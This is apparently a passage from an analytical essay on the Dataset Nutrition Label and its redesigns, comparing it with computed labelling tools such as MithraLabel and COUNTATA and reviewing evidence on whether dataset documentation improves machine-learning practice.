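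Holland and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but they describe the module as giving "initial evidence" that calls for further analysis, which is fair for an area correlation. To find out whether companies pay white doctors more, a specialist would need data on the doctors themselves.

Another weakness is that the Pearson correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose the five invented areas received $5,000, $2,000, $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000. Anyone who knew an area's white share could work out its payments exactly, yet r would be zero, because the fall on one side cancels the rise on the other. The module also tests only one variable at a time. A drug, a state and an amount might each predict race poorly alone but much better together, and a model trained on all three could use the combination.

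Holland and colleagues concede that the Label may not prompt the right questions and may leave some biased data undetected. They note that zip codes are far from the only proxy and that more will emerge as models grow more complex. They respond that people can add new methods to the Label as modules when these become available. This hope is reasonable, but Chmielinski and colleagues report that the team set the quantitative modules aside when it rebuilt the Label.

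The prototype already ran one suitable method, BayesDB, which can estimate the probability that two columns depend on each other in any way, not just linearly. In the satellite data, Mansinghka and colleagues found that BayesDB clearly identified the links that the laws of physics create between a satellite's orbital period and its highest and lowest points, while ordinary correlations missed them. The team could have added the Census columns to the payments table and used BayesDB to look for payment variables that depended on race. The salary survey shows that BayesDB might have missed some, but it would have been a better way to search for proxies than a list of correlations.

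The ground truth may be wrong or unsuitable, and Holland and colleagues recognise that a comparison with bad data could be useless or even harmful. They propose making Labels for the comparison datasets too, with room for comments so that the publishers can respond to problems. These Labels would help a reader decide how far to trust the comparison, but they would not correct the correlation. Someone would also have to check the Census against another source to find out which problems its Label should list. A Label for the Census would at least show that the data date from 2010, three to five years before the payments.

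These choices make it hard to accept the team's rating of the module as "low" in subjectivity. Holland and colleagues consider a module subjective when it relies on the Label's author to decide what to ask of the data and how. The formula here is objective, since anyone who applies it to the same numbers will get the same r, but someone first has to choose the comparison dataset, its year, the demographic groups, the size of the areas and whether to use totals or amounts per person. The last choice alone reversed the result in the invented example. Holland and colleagues also note that changes in the ground truth data could turn an unsuitable dataset into a suitable one.

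## What was tested, and why the makers rebuilt the label

Even imperfect modules could be worth having if they led people to choose better data. Holland and colleagues write that a specialist could use Labels to compare several datasets quickly before choosing one, and to discard or repair bad ones, which would lead to better models. They also expected specialists to get used to questioning data, even data without a Label, and publishers to start making Labels for whatever they released. They thought a Label might one day stand in for a dataset that its owner could not release.

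Holland and colleagues tested none of the Label's claimed benefits. They present its usefulness as a hypothesis and the prototype as support for it, but the prototype shows only that a small team could build seven very different modules, from a typed description to a BayesDB model, and put them on one web page. They report no trial in which specialists used the Label, and no comparison between models trained with its help and models trained without it. They had also made only one Label, so nobody could have used Labels to compare two datasets.

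They nonetheless conclude confidently that the better process "will produce higher quality AI models" and call the Label "useful, practical, timely, and necessary". Elsewhere they are more careful, recommending tests of different designs and planning to put Labels on open datasets and study the effects.

The team could have run a simple trial by asking two groups of specialists to work out how much companies spent promoting each drug, giving the Label to only one group, and counting how many people in each noticed that ProPublica had repeated the full amount of a payment for every drug the payment covered. The group with the Label might even have done worse, because the Label's Variables module defines the amount as if each row were a separate payment. The Label also may or may not save time, since a specialist who takes a warning seriously has more to investigate.

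### A Label in place of the data

An auditor may need to know what went into a company's model when the company cannot publish the data, perhaps because they include medical records. Holland and colleagues call using a Label for this "an intriguing, even if distant, possibility". One obstacle is data exposure, which they rate low only for Metadata and Provenance. From those modules, an auditor would learn the size of the file and who supplied it. To find out whether a column acts as a proxy for race, the auditor would need modules such as Pair Plots or Ground Truth Correlations, whose exposure they rate high. They warn that even figures on how values are distributed could, in theory, help an adversary approximate the data.

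The rating for Ground Truth Correlations may be too cautious. A company could release a few broad results fairly safely, because one correlation calculated over thousands of zip codes reveals almost nothing about any one doctor. The risk is greater with a heatmap cell that contains a single doctor, which may reveal a great deal about that person.

The harder problem is whether a private dataset's Label can be trusted. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's owner would probably have to make it. The auditor would then depend on figures from the company under audit, with no data to check them against, whereas anyone can check the nutrition label on a box of cereal by buying one and sending it to a laboratory.

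### The redesign of 2020

After the 2018 launch, the team asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts and product managers for their views. Chmielinski and colleagues report that people use a dataset for so many purposes that a single fixed Label cannot serve them all. Many data scientists wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time, expertise or tools to find the relevant information. They also tended to arrive with a use in mind, so they looked for problems that would affect that use rather than browsing general facts.

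Chmielinski and colleagues don't say how many people they heard from or what they asked, so their evidence is closer to customer feedback than to a study. But it fits what happened with Dollars for Docs. The repeated dollar amounts matter to someone adding up the spending but not to someone counting the doctors, and the prototype showed both the same page without a warning.

The second-generation label matches its alerts to the reader's intended use of the dataset. One prototype covers the COVID Tracking Project, *The Atlantic*'s collection of pandemic figures for each US state. The reader first sees an overview of the dataset, then opens a second pane to choose a use case and a "prediction", meaning the statistical approach to it. The label then shows the alerts that apply to that combination. A third pane contains written answers to questions about the dataset's composition, provenance,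 collection and management. The team took many of these questions from Datasheets for Datasets, a proposal it had described in 2018 as complementary to its own.

The alerts are colour-coded. According to the project's Q&A page, red marks a problem with no known way to mitigate it, such as missing data, and yellow marks a problem with a known way, such as a licence restriction, which the user can obey. Green marks information that needs no action. The scheme is slightly awkward because it ranks problems by whether someone can fix them and not by how much damage they do, so a few harmless gaps could be red while a serious error with a known correction is yellow.

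Still, a good alert is more useful than most of what the 2018 prototype offered. Consumer Reports describes one on the label for a New York City housing dataset, which people might use to predict the number of rent-stabilised flats. The alert warns that some counts of existing flats are estimates and explains how to identify them so that analysts can remove them. A similar two-sentence note on Dollars for Docs would have dealt with the repeated payments.

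The team set aside the quantitative modules to make this change because, Chmielinski and colleagues explain, the feedback had stressed context. They say they will probably bring quantitative measures back as additional modules. Dropping the modules was a considerable loss, because a reader of the 2018 Label could work out from the Statistics module that the file covered only one programme year, which nobody on the team had written down. A purely written label contains only what its author noticed and chose to mention.

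### Problems the makers named

Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge the new design's weaknesses. One is that datasets change, as the COVID figures did while the team was describing them. They date each label and argue that much of its content stays valid as long as the use cases and the structure of the dataset do. This only partly solves the problem, because if a state began to count tests instead of people tested, the columns would look the same but the numbers would mean something else.

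Private datasets were difficult to label because the team had to see the data. Chmielinski and colleagues were considering automated methods for such datasets. The Data Nutrition Project, the nonprofit that grew out of the 2018 team, has since offered to work with owners of proprietary data on certified labels. This solves the problem of access but makes the labeller a partner of the data's owner.

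No one can list every use of a dataset in advance. The team chose the use cases with dataset owners and subject experts, and advises people with other plans to consult experts themselves. The most unusual projects therefore get the least help, although they may be the most likely to use data that doesn't suit their purpose.

Finally, someone could use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults. Chmielinski and colleagues say this was impossible with the 2020 version but might become possible later. They give no reason, but it was probably impossible because the team was making all the labels itself. That protection weakens once publishers can make their own. Data x Direction's *Data Tools*, a guide for data teams, describes the project's LabelMaker, which produces a label from the answers to 51 questions and relies on the judgement of whoever answers them.

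### The third generation and the project today

The Data Nutrition Project dates its third-generation label to 2022 and says the label builds on the modular framework of 2018. It keeps the food-label analogy and the standard summary of metadata. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* describes four panes, covering the label itself, the metadata, a matrix of use cases, and the risks of drawing inferences from the data. The project's list of the label's contents includes intended uses, cleaning, ethical reviews and the subpopulations in the data. It doesn't include pair plots, a probabilistic model or correlations with a ground truth dataset, so the quantitative modules do not seem to have returned in this version as promised.

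Consumer Reports lists research with users among the project's planned milestones, along with the launch of the new label and its maker tool in early 2023. The label was therefore already in its third design when research on its "utility and legibility" was still planned.

The project worked with the United Nations' Humanitarian Data Exchange on quality measures in 2023 and won funding that year to work with a dermatologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center on a framework for auditing medical AI. A directory of civic technology projects listed it as active in April 2025. It is hard to tell how many people use the labels in 2026, and the project's site gives no count.

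### Labels computed from the data

While the team moved towards written answers, *MithraLabel* (Sun, Asudeh and colleagues, 2019) proposed calculating everything. It described the 2018 Label as "manually constructed". That description fits the later generations of the Label well, but it does not fit Statistics and Pair Plots, which software could generate from the file.

A MithraLabel user uploads a table, picks a task such as ranking or classification, and names the columns to protect, such as race and sex. The system then fills the label with "widgets", much like modules. One lists groups with too few rows, and others show missing values, outliers or correlations with the protected columns. MithraLabel was tailoring labels to a task a year before the Data Nutrition Project did, though its four tasks are much broader than predicting rent-stabilised flats.

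Sun and colleagues use people's choices to decide which widgets to recommend for each task. Whenever a user assembles a label of *k* widgets for a task, each widget gains 1/*k* of a point for that task, and the system later recommends the widgets with the most points. Graduate students in the lab supplied the first choices. The scheme relies on data scientists mostly picking informative widgets, although the argument for labels began from the worry that they don't check their data enough. If few users think to look for under-represented groups, the widget that shows them will earn few points and the system will stop suggesting it.

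*COUNTATA* (Moskovitch and Jagadish, 2020) focuses on how many rows a dataset has for any combination of characteristics. The 2018 Statistics module counts one column at a time, which can mislead. In *COUNTATA*'s 18-row sample of criminal-justice records, six people are under 20 and six are married. If age and marriage were unrelated, about two people would be both (18 × 6/18 × 6/18), but none are.

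Storing a count for every combination would avoid the error, but the list can grow as large as the dataset. Countata stores the counts for each single value, plus the counts for every combination of a few selected columns, and estimates the rest:

estimated count = stored count of the combination × the share of all rows with each remaining value

If the label stores age and marital status together, it records that six people in the sample are married and aged 20–39. Half the rows are women, so the estimate for married women of that age is 6 × 9/18, or 3, which is correct. If the label instead stores gender and age together, the estimate is 6 × 6/18, or 2. That is no better than using single columns alone, because gender and age are unrelated in the sample. Finding the best columns to store together within a size limit is NP-hard, which means no efficient exact method is known, so the system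 uses a shortcut and reports the label's average and largest errors.

This improves on the 2018 Probabilistic Model module in one important way, by showing readers how wrong the estimates may be. The errors are in numbers of rows, however, so they matter most for small groups, which people worried about bias most need to check. An error of 20 rows is trivial for a group of 5,000, but it could mean that a group the label puts at 20 is completely absent.

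Software can recalculate a label whenever the data change, apply the same method to thousands of datasets, and run on a company's own computers without showing an outsider the rows. But it can use only what is in those rows. In Sun and colleagues' example, software can find that Black defendants have more prior arrests on record, but the researchers' explanation, which involves policing practices and segregation, comes from outside the table.

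More recent systems try to automate the written part too. *CroissantMiner* (2026) extracts and checks descriptions in Croissant, a machine-readable format for facts about machine-learning datasets. *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for software that generates documentation for models and datasets. Such tools can save people much of the typing, but they cannot recover how people were recruited for a dataset, or whether they consented, if nobody recorded it.

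### Whether documentation changes practice

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on datasheets, not on this Label. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a plan from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its cameras and then recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". The engineers also received 171 sample photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet, which stated that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male and that the people in them had not necessarily consented to their use. All 23 then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do.

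Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence. By Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small groups, a gap at least that large would occur about 22% of the time even if the datasheet had no effect.

Boyd's screen recordings are more persuasive than the totals. Four of the seven raised their first concern while reading the datasheet. The other three did so while looking at the photographs or the shops' plan, much like the four engineers who had no datasheet. Boyd later interviewed everyone and ended by asking directly about ethical or legal issues. By then 22 of the 23 had named at least one, and the exception had a datasheet but never opened it. Most of these engineers evidently knew enough to see a problem but needed a reason to look for one, as the Label's makers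 had assumed, though for seven of them a direct question was enough.

The experiment did not follow participants until they had finished a model, so it cannot show whether noticing a problem led to a better model. It also used a candid datasheet that stated two of the faults explicitly. The results support the written questions and warnings in the second and third generations of the label more than the histograms and correlations of 2018.

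*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites evaluations in which people found information faster and did better on tasks with card-based designs than with narrative documents. Those cards, by Bogucka and colleagues, describe the risks and benefits of whole AI systems, so the result supports a short, standard layout but not any particular content for datasets.

None of this helps if the documentation is missing, as it usually is. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that in July 2022 only 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets (28%) on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data, had a description page with anything on it. Filled-in pages often omit the difficult parts. *CroissantMiner* cites a 2024 analysis in which the responsible AI sections were complete less than 2% of the time.

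Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) made the most detailed count in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, a study first published in 2023. They checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, against a list of facts that good documentation should include. Very few datasets documented even half of these facts. Recommended uses appeared for 62% of the datasets, but uses to avoid appeared for only 2%. The second-generation label was designed mainly to give that kind of warning.

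Their list also included four of the 2018 modules by name. They found no pair plots, probabilistic models or ground truth correlations for any of the 100 datasets. Those three modules had clearly not spread to the most downloaded datasets, but many of these datasets were old, so this is not a fair test of whether new publishers took up the idea. Basic statistics, the fourth module, accompanied every dataset on Kaggle and OpenML but none on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to what each repository builds into its pages.

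That finding supports a criticism in *Symphony* (2022), which presents a rival tool. *Symphony* faults the 2018 labels for showing only simple summaries without samples of the data, and for not working inside the platforms that practitioners already use. Practitioners who say they are short of time have to visit a separate website to read the label.

Publishers have little reason to make that effort either. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research that found that documentation for models and datasets is often incomplete and lacks a clear purpose or organisational incentives. Some regulators have begun to demand summaries of training data in a set format, but *TEDI* (2025) notes that no global standard specifies what a dataset's documentation must contain.
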